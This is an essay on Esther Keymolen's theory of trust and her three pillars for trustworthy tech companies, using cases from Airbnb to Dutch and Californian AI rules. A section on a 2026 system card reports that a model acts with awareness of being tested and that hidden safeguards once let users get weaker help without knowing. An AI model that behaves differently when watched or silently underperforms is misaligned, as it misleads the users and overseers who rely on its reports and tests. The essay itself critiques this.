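# Esther Keymolen on what makes tech companies trustworthy and whether they keep their AI ethics promises

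## Keymolen's theory of trust in digital services

Esther Keymolen is a philosopher of technology who studies why people trust digital services and what the companies behind them must do to deserve that trust. She is Professor of Digital Technology Regulation at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and heads TILT, the university's institute for law, technology and society. In *Trustworthy tech companies* (2023), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, she asks what makes a technology company trustworthy and warns that many companies may talk about ethics without acting on it.

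Keymolen earned her first degree in vocal jazz and pop music in Rotterdam and then studied philosophy at Erasmus University. From 2008 to 2011 she worked for the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government. She completed her doctorate at Erasmus, taught at Leiden from 2014 and moved to Tilburg in 2018. Tilburg University dates her chair from April 2022 and lists her advisory work for Dutch public bodies, including the national police, the judiciary, the provinces, the city of Eindhoven and a finance ministry committee on the tax office's risk models and algorithms.

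To trust is to rely on another with positive expectations while accepting that they could let you down. The one who trusts is the trustor, and the one they trust is the trustee. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a person or company deserve trust, whether or not anyone gives it. People may trust a fraudster with a good website and distrust a careful company with a bad reputation.

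Because people can trust a company that isn't trustworthy, a company can gain by merely looking responsible. Ethics washing means using ethical language or programmes to look responsible without changing what the company does. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, notes that critics have linked the industry's promotion of trustworthy AI both to ethics washing and to the use of self-regulation to fend off new laws.

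### Acting as if

The theory behind the article comes from Keymolen's dissertation, *Trust on the Line* (2016), which begins with an ordinary day. Someone wakes up, reads on a smartphone that the US National Security Agency has built secret back doors into the internet, is not very surprised, and checks the weather. Later the same person accepts LinkedIn requests from near strangers, pays a friend through a bank's website after glancing at the green icon in the browser, and clicks on a holiday advertisement that has been following them around the web. They know about the surveillance and the trade in data but carry on anyway, which raises the question of why people trust when they have clear reasons not to.

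Keymolen answers that trust consists of this apparent contradiction. Anyone who knew how things would turn out would not need to trust. People who trust act as if the outcome were certain, while knowing that it is not. She declines to offer a final definition beyond this, which is understandable given that a review she cites found more than 70 definitions in research on trust between organisations alone.

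Keymolen takes the minimum conditions for trust from Guido Möllering, a professor of organisation and management. The trustor must expect something good of the trustee, though not always consciously. People often notice that they trusted a friend with a scarf only after the friend has left it on the train. The trustee must also be free to do harm, and more information cannot remove that freedom. Möllering sorts earlier theories into three groups, which explain trust by rational calculation, by routine, or by the gradual experience of working together. All of them supply grounds for trusting, but they leave out the step from incomplete grounds to action, which Möllering calls a leap of faith.

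Keymolen draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to explain what the leap is for. In a 1968 book, he argued that trust reduces complexity. Other people may act in unforeseen ways, and the future could go in more directions than anyone can plan for, so a person who took every possibility seriously would be unable to act. Luhmann also held that trust needs a familiar world of shared assumptions that people do not stop to question. He distinguished trust in people from confidence, or system trust, which is how people rely on banks and bridges without weighing alternatives. People blame the government when a bridge collapses, but they blame themselves for choosing a babysitter who turns out badly.

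Keymolen draws on the philosopher Helmuth Plessner to explain why the uncertainty never goes away. Plessner held that humans, unlike other animals, can look at their own lives from the outside, so they know that everything could have been different. This distances people from the world, from one another and even from themselves. They bridge that distance with things they make, such as language, institutions and tools, but only temporarily. These things also have effects that their makers did not choose. A telephone call, for example, differs from a face-to-face conversation even when the words are the same.

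Keymolen admits that Luhmann might well have disliked being paired with Plessner, since he later said that he had never liked Plessner's branch of philosophy. But the pairing matters to her theory, because if people always reach one another through some artefact, nobody can understand trust online by looking only at the two people involved. She has kept to this view of human beings. According to Tilburg University's *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans*, she argued in her inaugural address of April 2024 that regulation will never be effective unless it accounts for the fact that people are never entirely predictable.

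People may keep using a service because they trust it, but also because their friends use it or because they have given up on finding anything better, which complicates the opening puzzle. Keymolen says that retreating from technology is not a meaningful option. She also says that people must have some sense that something is at stake before their reliance can be called trust. By that standard, much of everyday internet use is confidence or dependence rather than trust. Her model still holds, because it describes what shapes people's reliance on a service, whether or not that reliance counts as trust.

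### The four-part model

Keymolen divides online trust into context, construction, curation and codification. Context is what users experience and do through a device or platform, including how they deal with other people there. Construction is the design of the hardware and software, including the algorithms that collect data and select what each user sees. Curation refers to the actors who build, run and govern the service. These "curators" are often companies, but they can also be governments or international organisations, and they have their own interests. Codification covers the rules, including terms and conditions, privacy policies, technical protocols and laws.

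Users directly experience only the context. A well-designed app leads them to ask whether it works, and while it does, they have little reason to ask who collects their data or what the small print allows. Keymolen thinks much research on trust makes the same mistake by looking only at context. She offers the model for both describing and judging a service, since it helps people find where a problem lies and who could fix it.

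### Airbnb

Keymolen uses the four parts to argue against Rachel Botsman and Roo Rogers's account of trust on Airbnb, the platform through which people rent out rooms and homes to travellers. By 2015 Airbnb had more than 35 million registered users and 1.2 million places to stay. In their 2010 book *What's Mine Is Yours*, Botsman and Rogers presented it as a sign that the internet was bringing back the trust villagers had in neighbours whose reputation they knew. On their account, the company supplies the tools, and hosts and guests build the trust themselves.

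Guests choose a host by reading reviews, looking at the host's photograph and exchanging a few messages, so Botsman and Rogers seem to have a point if one looks only at context. But these tools are weaker and less neutral than they appear. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, whose study Keymolen cites, examined 600,000 listings and found that nearly 95 per cent had between 4.5 and 5 stars, so the ratings hardly help guests tell a good host from a mediocre one. Another team found that review scores had no effect on prices, whereas the host's photograph did seem to sway guests. Photographs also create problems, as Edelman and Luca found that non-black hosts charged about 12 per cent more than black hosts for an equivalent rental.

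Construction determines which hosts a guest sees. Airbnb's search algorithm ranked listings by quality, ease of booking and the guest's preferences, and it counted a cancelled booking heavily against a host. In April 2015 the company began to weigh hosts' preferences as well, which raised the number of matches by 3.75 per cent. Such sorting is useful, since a traveller who faced over a million listings in random order could hardly begin to trust anybody, but it also means that the company has narrowed the choice before host and guest make contact.

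The company's own part, curation, grew after 2011, when guests ransacked a home and the host wrote publicly that Airbnb had let her down. Airbnb set up a trust and safety team that included former intelligence officers and government investigators. It gave each user a trust score and investigated those who scored too low. It blocked messages that mentioned Western Union, which could mean that someone was trying to bypass its payment system. In 2013 its staff called every group of eight or more that had booked in New Orleans for the Super Bowl to remind them to treat the homes with care.

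Most of this helped users, but some of Airbnb's measures also protected its income, a fee of 6 to 12 per cent of each booking. It stopped hosts and guests from exchanging phone numbers before they booked, although it would connect a call on request. The ban made fraud harder and kept payments on the platform, but it also removed a simple way for strangers to check each other out. That would be odd if Airbnb's only role were to help them trust each other.

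Codification brought in rules that Airbnb did not write. New York State let residents rent out their homes for less than 30 days only if they were present. In 2013 a city board fined one host, Nigel Warren, $2,400, and he won his appeal only because his roommate had been at home. The state's attorney general then obtained the details of 124 hosts from the company and concluded in October 2014 that 72 per cent of the listings broke the law, a finding that Airbnb contested. One worried host asked on the company's blog whether everybody should take their listings down, an uncertainty that goodwill between host and guest could not settle.

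Keymolen calls the result interpersonal system trust. Host and guest experience their dealings as a matter between two people, although a company has ranked the candidates, monitored the conversation and set the terms. She argues convincingly that Airbnb shapes the conditions under which people decide. It is harder to say how much of their trust comes from the company and how much from each other, because she relies on Airbnb's public statements, press reports and other scholars' studies rather than a survey of hosts and guests.

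### From the user to the company

Another case in the dissertation, on hotel keys, shows more clearly who bears the risk. With metal keys, the hotel had to trust the guest to bring the key back, and some hotels attached a heavy weight to encourage this. Keycards were so cheap to replace that this trust hardly mattered any more. Then hotels began to put the key on the guest's smartphone, which gives the hotel data about the guest. In 2015, Hilton's privacy policy put information about the key's use in a category that the company could disclose "for any purpose". The guest is now the trustor and the hotel the trustee, though the guest may not notice the change.

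Telling users to be more careful makes little sense if they carry the risk while companies control the design. Keymolen says she began her research optimistic about what individuals could do online, but ended it convinced that the average user has little room to shape a service or even see how it works. In her epilogue, she objects that the burden of creating trustworthy interactions too often falls on users, who can only take a service or leave it. She wants companies, designers and governments to share that burden.

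By 2020, Keymolen had shifted to asking what a company owes the person who uses its AI application. In a biography for CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, she still describes her focus as what trust and trustworthiness mean to that person.

Public debate had moved the same way. According to Tilburg University's *Trust and trustworthiness in the data-driven age* (2020), her seminar at Radboud University that February discussed voice assistants that eavesdropped on users, data breaches, and the scandal around Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Public bodies and companies had responded to such incidents by talking about trustworthiness. In 2019 a European Commission expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which call for lawful, ethical and technically robust AI, and several technology companies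 made trustworthiness a key corporate value.

Keymolen complained that the word remained vague. She saw a risk that, without a clearer idea of what it demands of a company, all this attention would amount to lip service. The guidelines are not binding, and they have not ended the argument. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI*, describe the term as contested and point to the growing power of Big Tech and the fear that AI ethics lacks the institutional backing to enforce anything.

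On 5 March 2020, Keymolen gave an invited talk at IBM in the Netherlands titled *Trustworthy tech companies* (2020). In June 2022, she gave a keynote at an online University of Toronto conference, where she argued that as long as nobody knows what to expect of technology companies morally, they can claim to have users' interests at heart while dodging responsibility (Tilburg University, 2022). Her answer, published in *Trustworthy tech companies* in January 2023, is that a company must give assurances about what it can and cannot do, have the competence to back them up, and be committed to using that competence for the people who rely on it.

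## Assurances and competence: what a company must show and be able to do

Keymolen took her three pillars from what philosophers say about trustworthy people and asked how each would have to change for a company. Her main source is Karen Jones, who calls a person trustworthy in some area of life if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that you are counting on her as a compelling reason to do what you expect. Alfano and Huijts apply the same definition to technology companies in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*. Nancy Potter similarly distinguishes trusting, which means taking a risk responsibly, from being trustworthy, which means taking responsibility.

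Russell Hardin thinks the trustor, the person taking the risk, has to judge whether the trustee sees the trustor's interests as part of his own. The trustee may do so because he values the relationship or his reputation. Keymolen accepts that such judgements matter, but objects that they leave the trustor with most of the responsibility. Jones gives the trustee a larger role than Hardin does.

These theories describe two people who can respond to each other, but Keymolen treats a company as a socio-technical system, a mixture of people and technology within an organisation. Most customers deal with its software and never meet its staff, and the staff know most customers only as data. So she has to work out who or what gives the assurances, and whose competence counts.

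### Trust or mere reliance

Many philosophers would object to Keymolen here, because they distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on something. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Katherine Hawley (2017) gives the example of campers with a leaking tent, who do not resent the tent but may resent the person who promised to mend it. Jones made the same distinction for machines in 1996, in a passage that Bareis quotes in *The trustification of AI*. She wrote that her old car is reliable rather than trustworthy, because one can only trust things that have wills.

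Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the debate and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or responsibility. Sceptics say that an AI system has neither. One of them, Joanna Bryson, adds that calling AI trustworthy helps companies shift the blame onto their software. By contrast, Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain, given enough evidence that it works. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that study participants found it natural to say that they trust an AI, but not that they trust the moon. This finding shows how people treat AI but doesn't settle whether they are right to treat it that way.

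Keymolen can stay out of this dispute because she treats the company as the trustee and the product only as the place where the company's assurances appear. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, gives another reason to focus on the company. Privacy law and platform governance tied trust to organisations, but policymakers now speak of "trustworthy AI" as if the system itself could earn trust. Angel argues that this language hides the power of the companies behind the system and the harm they can do through monopoly or manipulation, even when the software works.

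It remains to show that anyone can trust a company. Durán and Pozzi think it should not be very hard to extend trust from people to institutions, but Hawley doubts that we need to. Between individuals, she distinguishes trust from reliance because people don't owe us reliability in every respect, and we need the idea of trustworthiness to pick out where they do. For example, a headteacher who lets the children out at midday reminds Hawley to have lunch. If the headteacher keeps them in one day, she has betrayed nobody, because she never owed Hawley a reminder. Hawley argues that we can simply demand that institutions be reliable in the respects that matter to us. When an organisation publishes a misleading report, we can resent the people who produced it, even if we don't know their names, and we need not suppose that the organisation itself betrayed us. She does not regard these arguments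 as conclusive.

Keymolen's approach can meet part of this. Hawley is confident about the demand only for public institutions, whereas most technology companies are private and answer to shareholders. Knowing that an app is reliable is also not enough, because it may work flawlessly every day while leaking its users' data. The three pillars help to describe what a company should be reliable at, and for whom. If Hawley is right, they still list what makes a company reliable in protecting its users. Keymolen would lose only the idea that a company, as well as the people in it, can betray someone, and designers and regulators could manage without that idea.

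### Assurances in the product

Being trustworthy does little good if nobody can tell. Jones therefore describes rich trustworthiness, which also requires a person to signal reliably in which areas others can count on her. Alfano and Huijts explain that without such signals, people have to guess whom to trust or manage alone, and the trustworthy person gets no credit. People signal this by making promises and being clear about the limits of their competence. Keymolen adds that having already done something like what the other person needs is even more convincing.

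Keymolen thinks a company should present its assurances in the application itself, because that is what users deal with and it is too much to expect them to look for promises on a website. Designers currently aim for ease and efficiency, which leads people to trust a service whether or not it deserves it. Keymolen wants companies to design for trustworthiness instead, even if that makes the product less smooth to use.

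Keymolen begins with explainability, which means making a complex system understandable to people. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, identifies transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness. But most explanations come too late for her purpose or address the wrong people. Technical explanations help experts improve a system, and explanations for the public mainly clarify a decision after the system has made it. For example, a woman who learns why a bank's software refused her a loan has already had to rely on that software.

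Keymolen wants the explanation to come first, preferably as a conversation between user and application. Users should learn what purpose the makers had in mind, what data they tested the system on, how closely those data resemble the user's own situation, and what nobody should use it for. They should also learn whether the company's interests conflict with theirs, how the company handles any conflict, and whose interests come first. The questions about conflict are unusual because few companies would want an app to tell users that the company earns more when they stay longer.

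Such honesty may not benefit a company. Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people trust an AI system more when they can understand how it works. This weakens the business case for following Keymolen's advice, but it does not refute her, because she asks what would make a company deserve trust.

Keymolen's own example is a smart doll that learns from its conversations with a child. It gives stock answers at first, but as it improves, it tailors its answers to the child's circumstances, which makes it a better toy and also a better means of manipulating the child. She suggests that the doll should sound a warning when it reaches a new level of "smartness" and tell the parents and the child what it can now do. Designers normally try to remove such interruptions, but this one makes sense because the family may still think the doll gives only stock answers, as it did when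 they brought it home.

However, the company decides what counts as a new level, even if the doll learns gradually. An assurance is also of limited use to people who cannot act on it. A four-year-old may not understand the warning, and parents who do can only switch the doll off, unless the company lets them refuse the new ability.

### A system card from 2026

AI developers now publish long documents about how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, runs to more than 300 pages. It appeared three years after Keymolen's article, but her questions apply to it too.

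The card states clearly that Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic states which version it tested and names outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. It also reports that the model shows significant awareness of being tested, which makes it harder to infer from the tests how it will behave elsewhere. The introduction refers readers to a separate policy for prohibited uses.

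Anthropic also reports that some of the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its own service, claude.ai. That change alone would not protect someone who uses the model through another company's product.

The card's evidence on conflicts of interest is mixed. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and Fable 5 has safeguards against work on frontier AI development. The stated reason is that such help could speed up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. But the restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz implies this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* when he writes that the company does not want rivals to use the model for such work. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user",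 according to a passage that a Hacker News reader copied from the first version of the *System Card*. A customer could therefore have received weaker help without knowing it, which is close to the opposite of what Keymolen asks for. Anthropic revised the safeguards within two days, according to the card's changelog, and such requests now go to an Opus model, which Anthropic also makes.

The card's content answers several of her questions, some candidly. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash will not first read 300 pages, and Keymolen wants the answers to appear where the user is. Other companies make readers work harder. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for the limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) then refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI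 was more helpful. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a note warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in every setting.

### Honest and false assurances

All these documents come from the companies whose products they describe. Jones's definition excludes false signals because a richly trustworthy person signals reliably, but a user sees only the signal. A dishonest manufacturer could give its doll the same warning and its app the same frank tone. Designing for trustworthiness would then be another way to win users' trust, whether or not the company deserved it.

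A company cannot win trust by insisting on its good intentions. Alfano and Huijts cite research by Terwel and colleagues on carbon capture and storage, a technology for keeping carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere. People trusted an institution less when its arguments did not fit the motives they expected of it, as when a company gave environmental reasons. Alfano and Huijts suggest that a more trusted party could vouch for the company and put its own reputation at risk. They also want institutions to give affected people a real say in decisions, answer the questions those people actually have, and appoint more diverse leaders. In another experiment they cite, participants rated factual information more highly when it came jointly from dissimilar partners, such as an oil company and an environmental group, than when it came from one partner. However, these studies measured what people believed,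 so people might trust a false assurance just as much if a respected partner had also signed it.

Hawley offers a stricter way to read a company's statements by comparing a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. We ask whether the machine works and who maintains it, not whether anyone is being sincere. For a system card, we would ask who ran the tests, whether outsiders could repeat them, and who could change the text. Admissions that embarrass the company, like the one about self-harm, deserve some weight, but a company could also admit small faults to make readers more likely to believe it has no larger ones.

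Bareis doubts that profit-seeking companies will restrain themselves when they assess their own systems under the EU's AI Act. Keymolen mentions trusted third parties only briefly in discussing assurances, and she leaves audits to the third pillar. Her first pillar is therefore not enough on its own, which she accepts, since she insists that a company must meet all three conditions together.

### Competence beyond engineering

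To give honest assurances, a company has to know its own limits, including how its products may harm people. Technology companies usually describe their competence as having skilled engineers who can solve technical problems. Keymolen thinks this view is too narrow for products that play such a large part in society.

Keymolen finds support in an American proposal to treat data companies as information fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a lawyer, owes loyalty to people who depend on their expertise. Supporters, including the legal scholar Jack Balkin, argue that users depend on companies like Facebook and Google in a similar way, and that these companies present themselves as experts who deserve trust. Angel sides with two critics, Khan and Pozen, who argue that such appeals to trust reduce the problem to individual relationships and legitimize corporate power. Keymolen does not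 judge the proposal and borrows only the idea that a responsible company needs more than technical skill. The criticism applies to her account too, because a company might satisfy all three pillars and still have more power than any company should.

Keymolen also has in mind techno-moral competence, the trained ability of technology workers to see and respond to the ethical effects of what they build. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which studies the character traits a good person needs and how people acquire them through practice. A fair person works out what fairness requires in each case rather than doing the same thing everywhere. This takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what is right even in new situations where general rules do not easily apply, as often happens with new technology.

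Practical wisdom begins with perception. Keymolen borrows the phrase "just mode of looking" from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, who thought that the ego distorts what people see. Even people who sincerely want to help tend to describe a problem as one they are best placed to solve. Data scientists face a further difficulty because they encounter people mainly as labels, proxies and profiles. If a government holds more data on poor communities than on rich ones, its fraud-detection system will target the poor and miss fraud by the rich. Better engineering might not expose this problem, because the system could score well on the data it has, so somebody has to notice who is missing from that data.

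Keymolen would teach this alongside computer science and machine learning, because students still expect to be wrong and are more willing to listen. A privacy lawyer, an artist or a psychologist might join the class and show that a supposed data problem needs a different kind of answer. She draws on Ben Green for the content of the training. Green wants data science to serve a political vision of social justice, and he describes four stages in which practitioners become aware of real moral problems, reflect on them, direct their applications towards social justice, and develop ways of working that include a range of values.

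Directing the work towards social justice is the contestable step, because conscientious engineers may disagree about what makes a fraud detector just, and practical wisdom includes no procedure for settling their disagreement. Including other people's values helps, but someone still has to decide between them.

No individual can foresee every effect of a product, so Keymolen also wants teams with varied backgrounds and experience. Companies often try to compensate for uniform teams with focus groups or "personas", imaginary users who each represent a type of customer. The design justice movement goes further by having experts bring their skills to projects that a community has defined, instead of inviting the community into the experts' own projects. This could work well for a neighbourhood or a patients' group, but it is much harder to say who the community is for a service with a billion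 users, and its members may want incompatible things.

### The people who work with algorithms

Keymolen applies the same ideas to government in a reply to the legal scholar Karen Yeung. Yeung uses the term New Public Analytics for the growing use of data analysis to inform or automate decisions in public administration, and wanted to help lawyers find ways to hold it to account. In *New Public Analytics*, Keymolen (2023) agrees that law and oversight are necessary, but argues that the law only marks out an "action space" within which civil servants and private contractors still make choices. They can complete the required checks mechanically or carry them out in the spirit of the law.

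She asks these professionals to combine modesty with boldness. Modesty means remembering what the data leave out and accepting that technology never turns out quite as its makers intended. When one city let residents report damaged roads through an app, fewer reports came from areas with fewer smartphone users, and those areas fell behind on repairs. Boldness means getting involved while a system is still being developed, treating its design as a political matter that the companies should not settle alone, and speaking up when the system does harm.

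Keymolen thinks character needs support to achieve this. Professionals can hardly exercise judgement over a system whose workings they cannot see, and they can speak up more easily where the law protects whistleblowers and provides for public participation. Her argument is harder to apply to companies, because a civil servant who objects to a system can appeal to a public duty, while an engineer who objects to a profitable feature has to persuade a manager.

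Keymolen recognizes that locating competence in employees risks making them responsible for products they do not control. AI practitioners have told researchers that companies and governments limit what they can do. The company sets the goals and chooses the means, so an engineer may see what is wrong with a product and still have to release it. Her answer is the third pillar, which requires the company itself to be committed to using its employees' competence for the people who rely on it.

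## Commitment: why voluntary ethics needs law and enforcement

Keymolen begins her third pillar, commitment, with a distinction philosophers usually draw between internal and external motivation. People are internally motivated when they act well because someone is counting on them, and externally motivated when they act well for reputation or profit, or to avoid a penalty.

Jones considers external motivation an unreliable basis for trustworthiness, because the good behaviour stops when the incentive does. A carer who is gentle only because a camera is running does not deserve the family's trust, even if the camera is always on.

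Keymolen agrees about people but doubts that internal motivation alone can move a company. The staff of a global platform are too far from its users to respond to each one's reliance. Even if the service adapts to a user's habits, there may be nobody at the company who knows what that user stands to lose. Companies also answer first to their shareholders. Being trustworthy is easy while shareholders and users want the same thing, so the real test is when their interests conflict.

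She therefore gives external motivation a much larger role than Jones does. Avoiding fines and keeping customers are reasons a business already understands. In the technology sector, most of this pressure comes from law. She lists the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act and AI Act, the last of which was still a proposal when she wrote. Such laws reduce conflicts of interest by ruling out some ways a company could profit at its users' expense.

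### What compliance leaves out

Keymolen gives three reasons why a company that obeys the law may still lack commitment. First, it may treat the law as a box-ticking exercise. The GDPR requires companies to keep records and carry out impact assessments, and a company may think it has done enough once the paperwork is in order. Second, a company may follow procedures without protecting people, as when it asks for consent to use their data but never installs effective safeguards. Third, technology changes quickly, so a product can meet every existing rule and still not deserve trust.

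According to Tilburg University, Keymolen argued in her inaugural address of April 2024 that regulation wrongly assumes people control their own data. People accept cookies without knowing what they are agreeing to. Some need terms that nobody offers, such as a way to manage privacy as a group, and others would rather not know what the data reveal, such as their risk of an inherited disease. If she is right, even a company that asks for consent exactly as the law prescribes may not learn what its users want.

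She also criticised professionals for increasingly treating difficult legal and ethical questions about "fairness" and "dignity" as technical ones with a programmable answer. Civil servants do something useful when they check an algorithm for discrimination, but the check may not help a person who fits none of its categories. Keymolen thinks some of these questions need a public debate or a political decision instead.

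In her article, Keymolen gives two examples of what companies could do beyond the legal minimum. The law requires them to publish terms and conditions, which they could make readable and build into the app rather than write for lawyers. It also requires them to have a privacy policy, but even when that policy is complete and legally sound, users may find the way the company stores or shares their data unfair. She says a trustworthy company must then address users' interests and not hide behind the law. The privacy example demands more of companies, because sharing less data can mean giving up income, whereas clearer terms cost little and may even attract customers.

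### Ethics programmes and their critics

No law requires a company to adopt a code of conduct or a set of ethical design principles, so adopting one could be a sign of internal motivation. Keymolen takes such efforts seriously, and Tilburg University's *Esther Keymolen appointed Professor of Digital Technology Regulation* (2022) announced that her chair would pay special attention to this self-regulation. But she suspects that many companies treat data ethics primarily as marketing or a competitive advantage. In that case, the motivation is external, and the company's interest may fade once ethics is no longer profitable.

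A programme can also turn into ethics washing because nothing in the company depends on it. Keymolen wants companies to build ethics into their organisation and business model and to back it with enforcement mechanisms, which very few published AI guidelines have. Companies should report on what they do, and someone should audit those reports. Certification would make a programme harder to abandon quietly. She also favours mixed models, in which the state makes a tool such as an impact assessment mandatory. She says little about who should audit the reports or what should happen to a company that fails. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace has a conflict of interest too.

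Some critics would find these remedies too mild. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that the industry promoted ethics to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame distinguished three approaches: voluntary principles, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments but does little harm to profits, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans a technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third.

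In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that companies misuse the word "ethics", but defends ethics against critics who conclude that it is nothing more than company boards and codes. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into what we should do, which people can use to compare policies, including those that would take a decision away from a company.

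Keymolen agrees with Bietti that ethics is worth doing, but like Ochigame, she doesn't trust companies to do it unsupervised. Her audits and certificates would expose an empty programme, but they would not fully answer Ochigame, because a company with a well-audited programme can argue even more convincingly that legislators need not act. Her stronger answer is that voluntary ethics should operate only within limits set by binding law. That works if the law arrives in time, but it has not in the case she chose as her example.

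### The Dutch impact assessment

In 2021 Utrecht University developed a human rights and algorithms impact assessment (IAMA, from its Dutch initials) for the Dutch interior ministry. Organisations answer 57 questions about an algorithm's purpose, data, use and effects on human rights. *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022) asked the government to require this assessment before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication where possible.

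The House of Representatives adopted their motion on 5 April 2022. ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, welcomed the vote in *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*. It saw the motion as a way to prevent another childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and wanted every EU country to follow.

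But the motion was a request to the government, and the assessment did not become mandatory. Central government agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights effects of new high-risk AI systems, using IAMA or something similar. In 2024 the state secretary responsible for digitalisation told the Senate that she wanted to deal with the motion together with the new duties under the AI Act (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2024). By December 2025 the ministry still only recommended IAMA. A later state secretary promised to tell the Senate before the end of 2026 whether an assessment would become more binding (Ministerie van BZK, letter of the same title, 2025).

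The European duty has also been delayed. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that an amendment has postponed this part of the Act to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, more than five and a half years after the Dutch vote.

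An evaluation for the ministry gives some idea of what making the assessment mandatory might achieve. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) studied ten completed IAMAs from public bodies. In four, the organisation answered nearly all the questions fully and gave reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often only a few keywords long. Organisations also tended to answer from their own point of view rather than that of the citizens the algorithm might affect.

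This looks like the box-ticking that Keymolen fears, although here no law required the form. Yet every organisation said the assessment had started an ethical conversation that had hardly taken place before, if at all. An organisation may therefore have had a useful discussion even if its document is poor, and an inspector who read only the document would miss that. The six privacy assessments that came with the IAMAs were more consistently good. Legal pressure may have helped, since the GDPR makes some privacy assessments compulsory, but organisations have also had more practice with them.

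These results don't show how most IAMAs turn out. The ministry invited dozens of organisations and only five responded, and those five may have done so because they were already confident in their work. Utrecht also designed the tool for public bodies. The Dutch case can show how a state might make a voluntary assessment mandatory, but even if that had fully succeeded, it would not have covered most technology companies' own products.

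### Commitment or accountability?

A deeper difficulty with the third pillar is that outsiders can't see why a company acts. A company that cares about its users and one that fears a fine may publish the same policy and pass the same audit. Enforcement makes them harder to tell apart, since it gives both an external reason to behave. The pillar may therefore seem to reduce to accountability, meaning that somebody can detect a broken pledge and make the company answer for it. Regulators could pursue that without asking about motives.

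The best reply in Keymolen's text comes from Jones, who observes that removing competing considerations can make a nearly trustworthy party trustworthy. Suppose the managers of a health app would rather not sell data about their users' illnesses, but fear that rivals who sell such data will drive them out of business. If the law bans the sale for everyone, the managers can act on the concern they already had for users without fearing for the company's survival.

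This works only for managers who already care. An indifferent company would obey the same ban and look for another way to profit from the data, and for that company the third pillar really is just accountability. The difference matters where there is no enforcement, because only a company that cares is likely to rewrite its terms without being asked by a regulator, or to drop a profitable feature whose harm no outsider would have noticed.

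Outsiders could also look at how a company makes decisions, since they can sometimes learn whether safety staff have the power to stop a launch or whether managers' bonuses depend on how long users stay in the app. Keymolen doesn't define a company's motivation this way, but her demand that ethics be part of the organisation and the business model suggests a similar approach. Judging motivation this way would make the pillar easier to test, because rules about launches and bonuses leave records, while good intentions may not.

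Some companies will fail the test, however good it is, and their users will need protection. In her inaugural address, Keymolen said that fitting technology to people is essential but never perfect. According to Tilburg University, she therefore called for alternatives, checks and balances, exit strategies and solutions for when things go wrong. Someone misjudged by an automated system may need to turn to a human official, whatever the motives of the company that built the system. These measures are a useful addition to the three pillars, which describe a good company but do little to protect customers when a company falls short.

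### Binding companies to their own pledges

Keymolen wanted voluntary ethics to be backed by enforcement, and a California law now does something close to this for AI safety policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that he had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

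The text of SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature found that the major developers already voluntarily published frameworks describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but that not all of them reported enough. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish such a framework and comply with it.

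A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The penalty does not apply to statements the company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Some of SB 53's other duties match Keymolen's first two pillars. With each new model, a developer must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Keymolen wants an app to tell people these things, among others, but SB 53 requires only a report on a website. Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, so they no longer have to rely on persuading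 a manager.

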